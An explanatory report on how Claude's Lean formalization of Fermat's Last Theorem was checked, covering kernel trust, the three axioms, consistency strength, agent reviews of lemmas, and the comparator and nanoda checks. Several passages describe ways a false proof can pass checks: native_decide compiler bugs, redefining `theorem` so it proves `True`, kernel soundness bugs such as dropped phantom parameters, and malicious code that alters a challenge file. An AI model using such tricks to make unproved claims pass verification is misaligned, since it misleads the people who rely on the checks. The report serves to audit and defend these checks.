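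Those features also complicated the kernel's code and introduced a few soundness bugs. The compiler, operating system and hardware are a smaller worry, because people can repeat the check on different machines. Lean's own compiler matters only when a proof relies on the result of running a compiled program. Such proofs depend on an extra axiom, so anyone can identify them from the axiom list.

The kernel accepts any axiom that is a well-formed statement, even a false one. An author could declare Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. People therefore have to check which axioms a proof uses, and they usually allow only Lean's three standard ones.

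A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that an attacker could change a definition deep in a library where nobody looks, or use a Unicode character that resembles a familiar symbol. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to check because it needs only whole numbers, addition, powers and an inequality. A theorem about Galois representations would need many more definitions, and a reader would have to check all of them.

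### Independent kernels

Checking the same terms with a different program reduces the risk from a bug in the kernel. An exporter writes all the definitions, theorems and proofs to a file that other checkers can read. Mathlib's file is 5.9 GB and has 112.1 million lines, according to Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests and compares checkers. Nobody has to trust the exporter, because the checker will reject a proof that the exporter garbles, and a person can notice a changed statement when the checker prints it back.

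Lean's official kernel is written in C++. The best-known alternatives are nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and Carneiro's lean4lean, which is written in Lean itself. In a February post in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Joachim Breitner counted five separate checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena. By late November the arena listed 36 entries, some of them variants of one another, in languages including COBOL and TeX.

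The arena's tests include 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject and 150 valid ones that it should accept. The official kernel gets all of them right. Nanoda rejects every invalid proof and accepts 148 of the valid ones. It needs 16 minutes of computing time to check all of Mathlib, while the official kernel needs almost 34. In all, 15 of the 36 entries reject every invalid proof. The others decline some of the tests or give wrong answers. For example, one newer checker accepts two of the invalid proofs, although its developers describe it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts".

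A perfect score is reassuring, but the tests can cover only the kinds of error that somebody has already thought of. Running several kernels on the same proof also helps with other errors, because a false theorem would have to get past every kernel. This protection depends on how independent the kernels are. Lean4lean follows the C++ kernel's code closely and shares its data structure for storing expressions, so it probably also shares some of its bugs, according to the Lean Kernel Arena. Kiota, another Rust kernel in the arena, is a better example of independence because it was written from scratch and recalculates some information that other checkers may read from the export file.

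However, every kernel implements the same logic, so a second kernel does not help if that logic is inconsistent. Nor does it help if an axiom is false or the theorem is misstated.

### Verifying a checker inside Lean

Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean so that he could also use Lean to prove the checker correct. He defines the typing rules as mathematical objects, then proves that the program follows them. If the program infers a type for a term, the rules must give the term that type, and if it reports that two expressions are equal, they must be equal under the rules. Carneiro does not need to prove the converse, since a checker that rejects some valid proofs is still safe. Lean4lean rejects seven of the arena's 150 valid tests, though it accepts all of Mathlib.

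According to the 2026 paper, the main body of the checker is now verified. This covers type inference, the equality test and the two functions that simplify expressions. Three important parts are missing:

- **Adding theorems to the environment.** The proof treats the environment as fixed, while a real kernel adds each accepted theorem to it. Carneiro considers this the most significant gap, because nobody can use the kernel without that step.
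- **Inductive types.** Lean4lean can check them, but Carneiro has not yet worked out in full which rules a valid definition should add to the theory.
- **Some basic facts about the logic.** One is that all the types of a term are definitionally equal. Carneiro believes these facts, but his earlier proof of them contained the faulty lemma, and verifying the checker requires them in some form.

The verification also relies on an assumption about one low-level function that Carneiro calls unsound. The proof of correctness is therefore partial and conditional, and lean4lean is not a verified kernel. But Carneiro has already found a soundness bug in Lean through this work, when he tried and failed to prove a theorem about the checker.

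Even a finished project could not prove from within Lean that Lean is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system of this strength, so Carneiro plans to prove consistency under an extra assumption about large infinite sets. The correctness proof would apply directly only to lean4lean, but the official C++ kernel closely resembles it, so Carneiro hopes that verifying lean4lean will give strong evidence that the C++ kernel is correct too.

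The missing work on inductive types is probably the most worrying for now. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug in the official kernel, which *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traces to the handling of nested inductive types.

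## The axioms the Lean proof rests on

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses three axioms, which Lean's kernel accepts without proof. They come from Lean's standard library and are not part of the kernel's rules. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's official textbook, explains all three.

### Equivalent propositions are equal

```lean
axiom propext {a b : Prop} : (a ↔ b) → a = b
```

The name is short for "propositional extensionality". If two propositions imply each other, the axiom makes them equal. For example, P ∧ Q and Q ∧ P imply each other, so `propext` gives an equation:

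```lean
theorem and_swap_eq (P Q : Prop) : (P ∧ Q) = (Q ∧ P) :=
  propext ⟨fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩, fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩⟩
```

An author can then replace one with the other anywhere inside a longer statement. Without the axiom, the author would have to prove separately, for each longer statement, that the replacement doesn't change whether it is true.

### Related elements become equal in the quotient

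```lean
axiom Quot.sound {T : Type u} {r : T → T → Prop} {x y : T} :
  r x y → Quot.mk r x = Quot.mk r y
```

Mathematicians often treat different objects as the same for some purpose. In arithmetic modulo 7, for instance, 4 and 11 count as the same number. Lean has a built-in type `Quot r` for this, where `r` is the relation that decides what counts as the same, and `Quot.mk r x` is the class of `x`. On their own, these constructions don't merge anything, and one could take `Quot r` to be a plain copy of the original type. `Quot.sound` does the merging:

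```lean
def mod7Rel (x y : Nat) : Prop := x % 7 = y % 7

example : Quot.mk mod7Rel 4 = Quot.mk mod7Rel 11 := Quot.sound rfl
```

To define a function on the classes, an author must prove that it gives related elements the same value. A function that tests whether $x$ is divisible by 7 meets this requirement, but one that returns $x$ itself does not. If Lean allowed the second function, the equality between the classes of 4 and 11 would give 4 = 11.

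`Quot.sound` also implies function extensionality, the principle that two functions are equal if they agree on every input, such as $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 0 + x$. Lean's library proves this by taking the quotient of all functions by the relation "agrees on every input". Functions related in this way give the same output on each input, so a class can also be applied to an input. The classes of $f$ and $g$ are equal by the axiom, and applying these classes gives back $f$ and $g$, so $f = g$.

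### An element of any nonempty type

```lean
axiom Classical.choice {α : Sort u} : Nonempty α → α
```

`Nonempty α` is the proposition that the type `α` has at least one element. In Lean, a proof of a proposition carries no usable data, so a proof that an element exists does not provide one. The axiom produces an element from such a proof. For example, given a proof that some real number has square 2, it produces such a number but does not determine whether it is the positive or the negative root. Lean cannot compile a definition that uses the axiom this way, and it requires the author to mark the definition `noncomputable`.

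Under set theory's axiom of choice, every family of nonempty sets has a function that picks an element from each set. Lean's version looks stronger. The Imperial College notes *The axiom of choice* explain that Lean's axiom can be read as a single function that picks an element of every nonempty type.

### Excluded middle

The law of excluded middle says that every proposition is either true or false. Lean does not need a fourth axiom for it, because it follows from the other three by an argument known as Diaconescu's theorem. Take any proposition P and define two properties of propositions:

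- $U(x)$ means "$x$ = True, or P".
- $V(x)$ means "$x$ = False, or P".

True has property $U$ and False has property $V$, so the axiom of choice gives some $u$ with property $U$ and some $v$ with property $V$. The definitions of $U$ and $V$ imply that either P holds, or $u$ = True and $v$ = False, in which case $u \neq v$.

Now suppose P holds. Then every proposition has both properties, so $U(x)$ and $V(x)$ are equivalent for every $x$. `propext` makes them equal, and function extensionality then makes $U$ and $V$ the same property. Choice is a function, so it returns the same element for the same property, and $u = v$. Therefore, if $u \neq v$, then P is false. Either P holds or $u \neq v$, so either P or not-P holds.

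Wiles's proof needs case splits, for example between curves with an irreducible mod 3 representation and the rest. Excluded middle lets a Lean proof make such a split without a procedure for telling which case applies.

### Reading the list of axioms

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from the theorems it cites. The reference manual of Lean runs it on `nextOdd`, a small function that rounds a number up to an odd one and includes a proof that the result is odd:

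```
'nextOdd' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

The final theorem in Claude's proof rests on the same three axioms as Mathlib, and Anthropic set up the build to fail if the list were any different. Even a trivial fact can need all three, because Lean's tactics use them freely. The list therefore shows only that the proof assumes no other axioms, and is no sign of how deep the theorem is.

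A `sorry` anywhere in the proof adds an axiom with the name `sorryAx`. Buzzard's team at Imperial College runs the command on its top theorem, and the file records this output:

```
'PNat.pow_add_pow_ne_pow' depends on axioms:
[propext, sorryAx, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

According to a comment below it, the project will be complete when `sorryAx` no longer appears. The list does not show how many gaps remain or where they are, since one missing lemma produces the same entry as a thousand.

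The Imperial code also has its own axioms. One is Mazur's bound on rational points of finite order. If a theorem's list contained only this axiom and the usual three, its proof would be a complete deduction from Mazur's theorem. Another axiom, `knownin1980s`, proves any proposition. Contributors may use it only for results that an expert could easily have deduced from the literature before 1990, but Lean cannot enforce that rule, so it is logically no safer than `sorry`. A reader therefore has to know what each unfamiliar name in the list stands for.

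Trusting compiled code also adds an axiom. The tactic `native_decide` compiles a program, runs it and takes the answer as an axiom, which is much faster than calculating in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes what a bug in this process can do. In September 2026, shortly after Anthropic's announcement, the security company published a tiny Lean file that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, with the usual check marks in the editor.

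The file exploited a bug in a function that extracts part of a string. When given a very large starting position, the function should return the empty string according to its logical definition, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove both that the result was empty and that it was not, and any statement follows from that contradiction. The list of axioms revealed this because it included a fourth axiom, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, after the usual three.

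This fourth axiom, which recorded the compiled program's answer, was false. The kernel worked correctly, since it only accepted the axiom and drew a valid conclusion from it. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days of the report. Claude's proof has no fourth axiom, so it cannot depend on a bug of this kind.

A clean list applies only to the statement that the kernel received. In 2023, as a joke, a Lean user redefined the command `theorem` so that anything named `FLT` was silently replaced by the statement `True`. The file seemed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in one word, and Lean truthfully printed that `FLT` depended on no axioms. (Soundness bugs in the kernel are a separate risk, which the list cannot reveal either.)

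### How strong Lean's logic is

The list is also a poor guide to how much a proof assumes in the logician's sense. In *Consistency strength bounds from Lean proofs*, a discussion on Lean's forum, Hanson (2025) pointed out that "axiom" has a narrower meaning in type theory than in mathematical logic. Much of Lean's strength comes from its rules for inductive types and universe levels, which never appear in the list.

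Logicians usually measure the strength of an axiom system against ZFC and larger systems that add inaccessible cardinals. An uncountable cardinal $\kappa$ is inaccessible if the power set of any set smaller than $\kappa$ is also smaller than $\kappa$, and so is the union of fewer than $\kappa$ such sets. If such a $\kappa$ exists, the sets built in fewer than $\kappa$ stages, written $V_\kappa$, form a model of ZFC, so ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and so it cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists.

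Carneiro's 2019 thesis uses inaccessible cardinals to interpret Lean in set theory. A proposition becomes the empty set if it is false and a one-element set if it is true. `Type 0` becomes $V_\kappa$ for an inaccessible $\kappa$, `Type 1` becomes $V_{\kappa'}$ for a larger one, and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these levels, so it needs only finitely many inaccessibles. If Lean could prove a contradiction, so could ZFC with some finite number of inaccessibles.

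An interpretation in the other direction represents sets in Lean as trees whose branches are their elements. With $n + 2$ universe levels, it gives a model of ZFC with $n$ inaccessibles. The two systems are therefore equiconsistent, meaning that if either is free of contradiction, so is the other. Later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes in Lean 4.

Lean's theory is strong even without the axiom of choice. Logicians had expected that without choice, or something similar, it would be much weaker than ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows otherwise, with a proof in Lean that excluded middle alone implies the consistency of ZF, using two universe levels above `Prop`. Excluded middle is a hypothesis of the theorem, so Lean lists no axioms for it, even though ZF, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

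### What follows if Lean is consistent

This shows only that Lean is consistent if ZFC with finitely many inaccessible cardinals is. Proving that theory consistent would require a still stronger system. People believe it is consistent, and they have good evidence. Set theorists have worked with inaccessible cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction, and they have a fairly clear picture of the sets that these axioms describe.

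For Fermat's Last Theorem, though, Lean's logic only needs to be consistent. If the theorem were false, there would be positive integers with $a^n + b^n = c^n$ and $n > 2$, and one could in principle prove this equation in Lean by plain arithmetic. Applying Claude's theorem to these numbers would then give a proof of `False`. So if Lean's logic is consistent and the kernel checked the proof correctly, there is no counterexample. This holds even if inaccessible cardinals do not exist, as long as assuming them leads to no contradiction.

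This argument does not work for every statement about whole numbers. The twin prime conjecture is that beyond any number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. If the conjecture were false, no single calculation would show that, so a consistent system could still prove it. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, use the conjecture to explain why equiconsistency is not enough. They compare ZFC with the system that adds the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". The two are equiconsistent, but a proof in the second would persuade hardly anyone.

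In *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts*, Rute (2025) asked on Lean's forum whether anything stronger was known. Bresolin and Mamino answer this with a theorem about all statements that can be written using whole numbers, sets of whole numbers, addition and multiplication. Such a statement is provable in Lean with its three axioms exactly when it is provable in ZFC with finitely many inaccessibles. To prove this, they show that the numbers inside each of the two interpretations behave like the ordinary numbers of the system that contains them. They have also formalized in Lean the direction from set theory to Lean.

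Fermat's Last Theorem is one of these statements, so Claude's Lean proof implies that the theorem is provable from ZFC and some finite number of inaccessible cardinals.

### What the 1995 proof assumes

Wiles did not list his axioms, and logicians have argued about them since the 1990s. The argument concerns Grothendieck universes, very large sets that Alexander Grothendieck used to organize modern algebraic geometry. A universe is the same as $V_\kappa$ for an inaccessible cardinal $\kappa$, so assuming that universes exist is the same assumption that Lean rests on.

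In *What Does It Take to Prove Fermat's Last Theorem*, McLarty (2010) traces a chain of citations from Wiles to universes. At a crucial step, Wiles relies on duality results and cites a 1977 paper by Mazur for them. Mazur cites a work by Grothendieck and Jean Dieudonné, which uses collections too large to be sets in ZFC. Grothendieck justified such collections with universes. McLarty concludes that the published proof uses universes "in fact", although he agrees that one could remove them.

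Some deny that Wiles's proof depends on universes even through its references. Friedman (1999), in *report from expert*, reported an unnamed specialist's view that no trail leads from those references to universes, and that all the structures involved are finite or, at most, countable. Buzzard, replying to Hanson in 2025, called the claim "a completely incorrect rumour" that came from people who had read the references without understanding the proof. He said that Pierre Deligne had long ago redone the relevant theory, étale cohomology, within ZFC, in a book known as SGA 4½. McLarty, however, notes that the book explicitly uses very large collections and refers back to Grothendieck's seminar for some of the proofs.

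Most of this dispute is about what it means to "use" an assumption. McLarty looks at what the cited texts rely on, while Buzzard looks at what the mathematics needs. They agree that ZFC is enough for the mathematics. McLarty wrote in 2010 that nobody who had looked seriously at the proof doubted that one could rewrite it with sets only seven or eight levels above the whole numbers, though it would be much less clear.

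McLarty later showed that Grothendieck's general machinery can be founded on finite-order arithmetic, which has numbers, sets of numbers, sets of such sets, and so on for any finite number of levels. According to his abstract, quoted in the mailing-list thread *Fermat's Last Theorem question*, even the references that avoid universes use far more set theory than number theory needs. Wheeler (2023), in *Andrew Wiles' Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, discusses this work under a title stating that the proof "as expected" needs no large cardinal axiom.

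The main systems, from weakest to strongest, are:

| System | What it allows | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential function arithmetic | Whole numbers and powers, with induction only for statements without "for all" or "there exists" | Friedman conjectures that a proof exists |
| Peano arithmetic | Whole numbers, with induction for every statement about them | Open |
| Finite-order arithmetic | Also sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and so on | Enough for Grothendieck's machinery |
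| ZFC | Ordinary set theory | Enough for Wiles's proof |
| ZFC with finitely many inaccessibles | Also Grothendieck universes | Matches the logic of Claude's proof |

The machine-checked proof formally assumes more than Wiles's argument needs. Buzzard expected the same of his own Lean proof, because it would reintroduce universes. Counting the universe levels in a Lean proof gives an upper bound on the number of inaccessible cardinals it needs, but the bound is likely to be poor. When Carneiro wrote a program to do this for Lean 3, a trivial fact about finite sets turned out to use `Type 4`.

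Carneiro would prefer to check automatically that a proof never needs the full strength of a universe, so that a smaller set can replace it. This is difficult because universes are everywhere in Lean. Even the definition of a group involves a function into `Type`.

### Is Peano arithmetic enough?

Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only whole numbers, and McLarty describes a programme by the logician Angus Macintyre to show that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can prove it. Wiles's proof uses real, complex and $p$-adic numbers, which Peano arithmetic cannot treat as completed objects. Macintyre would replace them with finite approximations accurate enough for each step. Known results provide good enough approximations in some cases, but others need numerical bounds that nobody had when McLarty wrote.

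The set theorist Robert Solovay, in the mailing-list exchange *Proving FLT in ZF or PA*, thought that the proof belonged naturally in third-order arithmetic and that compressing it into Peano arithmetic would be "a heroic if not impossible task". McLarty is more optimistic. The blog post *A simpler proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2013) quotes him as believing that a proof about numbers alone is possible, but would be very hard and would require many new insights.

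Timothy Chow, who joined the forum discussion in October 2025, suspects that many people who ask whether Fermat's Last Theorem can be proved in Peano arithmetic really want to know whether it has an elementary proof. But a proof in Peano arithmetic might not be simpler than Wiles's. It could follow his strategy throughout and be far longer, because weaker axioms usually require more detailed calculations.

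### "The axioms of mathematics"

In a comment for Anthropic's announcement, Buzzard wrote that Claude's work proves the theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". This is accurate as a contrast with his own project. Claude's proof does not assume Mazur's theorem or any other result from the literature, and it contains no `sorry`.

The phrase is a little too generous if taken literally, because most mathematicians asked to name the axioms of mathematics would probably say ZFC, and Lean's logic is stronger. The Lean proof on its own shows that the theorem follows from ZFC and finitely many inaccessible cardinals. To conclude that ZFC is enough, we still need either human experts' knowledge of Wiles's argument or the kind of analysis Carneiro has in mind. But the difference matters very little for whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, because, given the Lean proof,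 the theorem is true as long as Lean's logic is consistent.

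## The checks run on Claude's proof

The list of three axioms is informative only if the kernel has checked the whole proof, from those axioms to the final theorem. That had not happened when Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem proved at 10 pm Eastern time on 17 August 2026. By then, Claude's agents had reviewed one another's statements, and the platform had checked about 30,000 proofs separately. Anthropic then rebuilt the whole proof, ran two outside checking tools on it, and gave Buzzard access to a machine so he could run his own check.

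### Agents reviewing agents

People wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem. Claude's agents wrote the other statements, any of which could be false, so other agents usually checked a statement before any agent tried to prove it. Anthropic's timeline of the run includes excerpts from these reviews, and Claude chose most of the excerpts.

Some reviews consisted mainly of calculation. On day 2 an agent was reviewing the part of Mazur's theorem that rules out points of order 19. One statement listed all the rational points of the curve

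$$y^2 + y = x^3 + x^2 - 9x - 15$$

as (5, 9), (5, −10) and the point at infinity. The agent substituted both pairs and got 90 on each side. This shows that the points are on the curve, but not that there are no others. For that, the agent relied on published work by John Cremona. A reviewer can do this, but a Lean proof cannot, so the agents still had to prove that the list was complete.

Other reviews consisted of arguments, some of which were wrong. On the morning of day 11, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma. Another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. No proof had used the lemma yet.

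Something similar happened that evening, about an hour and a half before the agents finished. A lemma cancelled multiplication by a number $r$ from an equation between two maps, but this cancellation can fail on an elliptic curve. For example, on $y^2 = x^3 - x$, doubling either (0, 0) or (1, 0) gives the point at infinity, although the two points are different. Similarly, if two maps differ everywhere by the same point $T$, with $rT = 0$, multiplying their values by $r$ makes them equal. The agent that approved the lemma had confused this with multiplying before applying the maps, where cancellation is valid. It found the mistake when another agent objected, and decided to post a correction.

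Neither error put the final theorem at risk. Even if every reviewer had missed a false lemma, a correct kernel would have rejected any attempt to prove it. The lemma would have stayed unproved and blocked everything that depended on it, so the reviews mainly saved time. On day 9, for instance, an agent found a false statement at about 10:10 am, and the agents corrected it and finished that branch of the proof before 1 pm.

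Agents can also refute a statement by submitting a Lean proof of its negation. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from another project on the platform. One agent planned a proof around a lemma, a second agent disproved the lemma, and the first then added the boundary condition it had left out.

### What "Proved" meant on the platform

Work on Prove2Me is divided into cards, each holding one theorem whose Lean statement ends in `sorry`. To prove a card, an agent submits a separate file with a theorem named `solution`, which must have exactly the same type and must not contain a `sorry` or any new axioms. The file can import other cards, including ones that nobody has proved yet. Lean then uses only the statements of those cards, which still end in `sorry`, and the new proof can rely on them as if they were proved. Once agents have proved all the imported cards, the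 platform marks the original card as proved.

This arrangement lets many agents work at once. An agent can prove a card without compiling the thousands of proofs that depend on it. Nobody can edit a statement after submitting it, so a finished proof does not break when someone else changes a file. Chen and colleagues argue that the separate checks therefore add up to a complete proof.

They are right in principle, but the conclusion relies on the platform's records. If the proof of card A imports card B and the proof of card B imports card A, both files compile, because each uses the other's statement without its proof, but neither card has been proved. Prove2Me is supposed to keep its graph of cards free of such loops, so anyone who trusts a "Proved" mark is trusting the platform's software and database as well as Lean. Lean's axiom list doesn't help detect loops at this stage, because any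 theorem that uses an imported placeholder inherits its `sorryAx`.

The agents knew that the whole proof still had to be rechecked. Within two minutes of the final card changing status, one of them called it a "Historic moment (modulo re-check)". At 10:25 pm, after a person on the team asked excitedly whether the whole theorem was now formalized, an agent planned a short reply that would avoid claiming too much. At about the same time, Claude wrote in an update that the platform checks cards one at a time, and that until someone had rechecked the whole tree, the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

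### Rebuilding the whole proof

The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source outside the platform. According to Claude's update, this recheck was to check that every proof's type matched its card, that each proof assumed only Lean's three axioms and the cards it had declared as imports, and that the graph had no loops and no unproved statements at the bottom. A recheck like this can expose errors in the platform's records, such as a proof filed under the wrong statement, but it still treats the cards separately.

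A day later the team built the entire tree as a single Lean project. Claude had expected this to take about a week, mostly to remove duplicated material. In a single project, every import leads to a real proof instead of a placeholder, so if the final theorem depends on a `sorry`, it appears in the theorem's list of axioms. The build fails if the list includes any axiom beyond the three standard ones, so it would have rejected the tiny false proof from Trail of Bits.

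A clean build takes 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 cores with 512 GiB of memory, or at most about 563 core-hours. Some of this work is repeated because the agents proved each card in isolation. By Claude's count, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the tree, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. About 11,700 files set their own limits on how much computation Lean may do, some of them 2,000 times the default.

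A successful build applies only to particular files and a particular version of Lean. Moving the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of the proof files, and 5,672 needed individual repair. Such repairs are usually needed because a tactic or a library name has changed, and they don't suggest that the mathematics was wrong. But anyone who wants to rebuild the proof on a much later version of Lean will probably have to make similar repairs first.

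### Comparator

A build can show that a proof written in good faith is complete, but it protects less against code that bypasses the kernel. To guard against such code, Anthropic ran comparator, a tool the Lean Focused Research Organization developed for competitions in which AI systems write Lean proofs.

Comparator takes two files. The challenge contains the trusted statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the solution contains the same theorem with a real proof. The tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, describes these steps:

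1. Build the challenge in a sandbox, which limits where its code can write, and export the result.
2. Do the same with the solution.
3. Confirm that the two statements match, along with all the definitions they use.
4. Confirm that the solution uses only the permitted axioms.
5. Send everything in the solution through Lean's kernel again.

The comparison in step 3 would catch the 2023 joke that silently replaced Fermat's Last Theorem with `True`. Step 5 would catch an invalid theorem that had bypassed the kernel during the build.

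Anthropic used a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, so Claude's own definitions could not affect the statement's meaning. Comparator confirmed that Claude had proved exactly this statement from the permitted axioms, and the kernel accepted the entire proof.

Comparator checks the whole proof, though one reader in a Hacker News thread started by jlebar (2026) thought it had checked only the final statement. It uses Lean's official kernel, so a bug in that kernel could let the same invalid proof pass both Lean's check and comparator's. Another reader in the thread mistakenly thought that any bug Claude had exploited would have to be present in comparator as well as in Lean.

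The guarantee also depends on a working sandbox and on the user trusting the challenge file and everything it imports. It does not hold if the user compiled the solution beforehand, because malicious code in the solution could have altered the challenge.

### Reading the final statement

Comparator can confirm that two formal statements match, but a person still has to read one of them. The theorem at the top of Claude's proof is that $x^n + y^n = z^n$ has no solutions in positive integers when $n > 2$. The single build also derives Mathlib's own version, `FermatLastTheorem`, from it. Mathlib spreads its version over three short definitions, which together amount to this:

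```lean
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ,
  a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ n ≥ 3` | For every natural number $n$ that is at least 3, which is the same as $n > 2$ |
| `∀ a b c : ℕ` | For all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, where Lean counts 0 as a natural number |
| `a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 →` | If none of the three is 0, so that all of them are positive |
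| `a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n` | Then $a^n + b^n$ is not equal to $c^n$ |

The conditions on $a$ and $b$ are necessary because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^n + 1^n = 1^n$ would otherwise be a counterexample. The condition on $c$ is redundant because if $a$ and $b$ are positive, then $a^n + b^n$ is too, so it cannot equal $0^n$.

A reader also has to know what the operations mean. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers, for example, stops at zero, so 2 − 5 is 0, and a formula that uses it can differ from the one a mathematician has in mind. This statement has no subtraction or division, and its addition and powers are the ordinary ones.

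Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem follows from Claude's final theorem, so a reader who is satisfied with Mathlib's wording does not have to study Claude's. Anthropic's announcement combines the two checks, describing comparator as matching Claude's theorem to Mathlib's statement. According to the more detailed timeline, comparator matched Claude's theorem to the reference file, and the build checked that this theorem implies Mathlib's `FermatLastTheorem`.

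### A second kernel

Anthropic also ran nanoda, the independent Rust kernel, on the released files, and it accepted every declaration. According to Lean's documentation for comparator, a user who runs both kernels needs only one of them to be correct.

Anthropic used a version of nanoda with two small patches for speed. It published the patches and says they leave the typing rules unchanged. This is worth confirming, since features added for speed have caused soundness bugs in Lean's own kernel. A specialist could do it without much trouble. According to a commenter in the thread started by jlebar, nanoda has only about 5,000 lines of code.

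### Buzzard's check

Anthropic e-mailed Buzzard about the proof in August. He didn't recognize the sender and assumed the e-mail was from a crank. After he learned that it was real, he compiled the code and ran comparator on it. He reported on Xena that "it checks out".

Buzzard worked on a machine with 96 cores and about 500 GB of memory that Anthropic had given him access to. The proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. If his build took about as long as Anthropic's, Mathlib would take roughly 18 minutes to compile on the same machine.

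His result is good evidence that the released files compile and that comparator accepts them. He is an expert in both the mathematics and Lean, and he was leading a rival formalization, so he had no obvious reason to be lenient. However, he did not supply the hardware. He also mentions compiling the code before running comparator, and if he did both on the same machine in that order, he did not strictly meet one of comparator's conditions. These reservations would matter only if someone had rigged the machine or hidden malicious code in the proof, which seems very unlikely.

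DAPLab and Anthropic both describe Buzzard as having reviewed the proof, but nobody could have read 13 million lines in that time. Buzzard's post describes the two mechanical checks and the mathematical route the code follows, and he does not mention running nanoda.

### Which checks were independent of Anthropic

Outsiders wrote most of the checking software, but Anthropic ran most of the checks:

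| Check | Who made the checker | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of statements | Anthropic (Claude) | Claude's agents |
| Separate checks of each card | The Prove2Me team, using Lean | The platform, during Anthropic's run |
| Recompilation and single build | Lean's developers, with Anthropic's build rules | Anthropic, then Buzzard (build only) |
| Comparator | Lean Focused Research Organization | Anthropic, then Buzzard |
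| nanoda | Chris Bailey, with the speed patches added | Anthropic |

Prove2Me is less independent than it looks, because Tianyi Peng, who leads the Columbia group behind it, is also a researcher at Anthropic and started the attempt on Fermat's Last Theorem. This does not matter, because the later checks do not rely on the platform's records.

Buzzard repeated the build and the comparator check, but the evidence that nanoda accepted the proof is still Anthropic's own report. Another commenter in the Hacker News thread noticed that a file in the public repository lists the proof's status as "self-assessed". Anthropic has released everything needed to test its report, so an outsider mainly needs a large enough computer. If someone ran both kernels on hardware that Anthropic did not supply, readers would no longer have to take the company's word for any of these results.

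## Errors in the checkers

Anyone who reruns the checks on Claude's proof should use up-to-date kernels. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers fixed eight confirmed soundness bugs, which are errors that let Lean accept a proof of something false. Claude's run took place during these repairs, from 7 to 17 August.

Because anything follows from a contradiction, people who look for soundness bugs usually try to prove `False`.

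Such bugs can go unnoticed for a long time. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post from the summer on the Machine Logic blog, mentions earlier ones in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too.

VulnCheck's security advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected by a bug that became known only in July 2026.

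### The first fix in July

Patrick Hulin found the first of the summer's bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Lean 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. The kernel did not check for undeclared variables in "opaque" definitions, whose contents it never unfolds. Exploiting this required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator users were safe because the exploit does not work on a kernel that runs separately.

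### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug in Lean on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it that day in Lean 4.32.2. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original author, published a postmortem on 1 August.

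The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, in which the type being defined appears inside another type. For example, a tree can be defined as a node with a list of smaller trees, so "tree" appears inside "list". The kernel handles this by generating an auxiliary type that represents "list of trees".

Some types also have phantom parameters, which are part of the type but do not appear in the data it stores. For example, a type of measurements could have a unit as a parameter but store only a number. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped the phantom parameters, so it never checked them. An author could put an ill-typed expression in a phantom parameter and use it to derive `False`.

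Lean's elaborator checks these parameters, so ordinary source code cannot trigger the bug. An author can trigger it only with a program that sends the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura describes it as a bug in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's theory, so adding the missing check was enough to fix it.

Comparator did not stop the false proof because the faulty definition survives export and comparator replays it through the same official kernel. Nanoda checked the parameters that the official kernel skipped, but a version only a week old accepted the proof because of a different bug. When a proof extracts a component from a structure, the expression names the type of that structure, and nanoda did not verify the name. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before Gopinathan's report.

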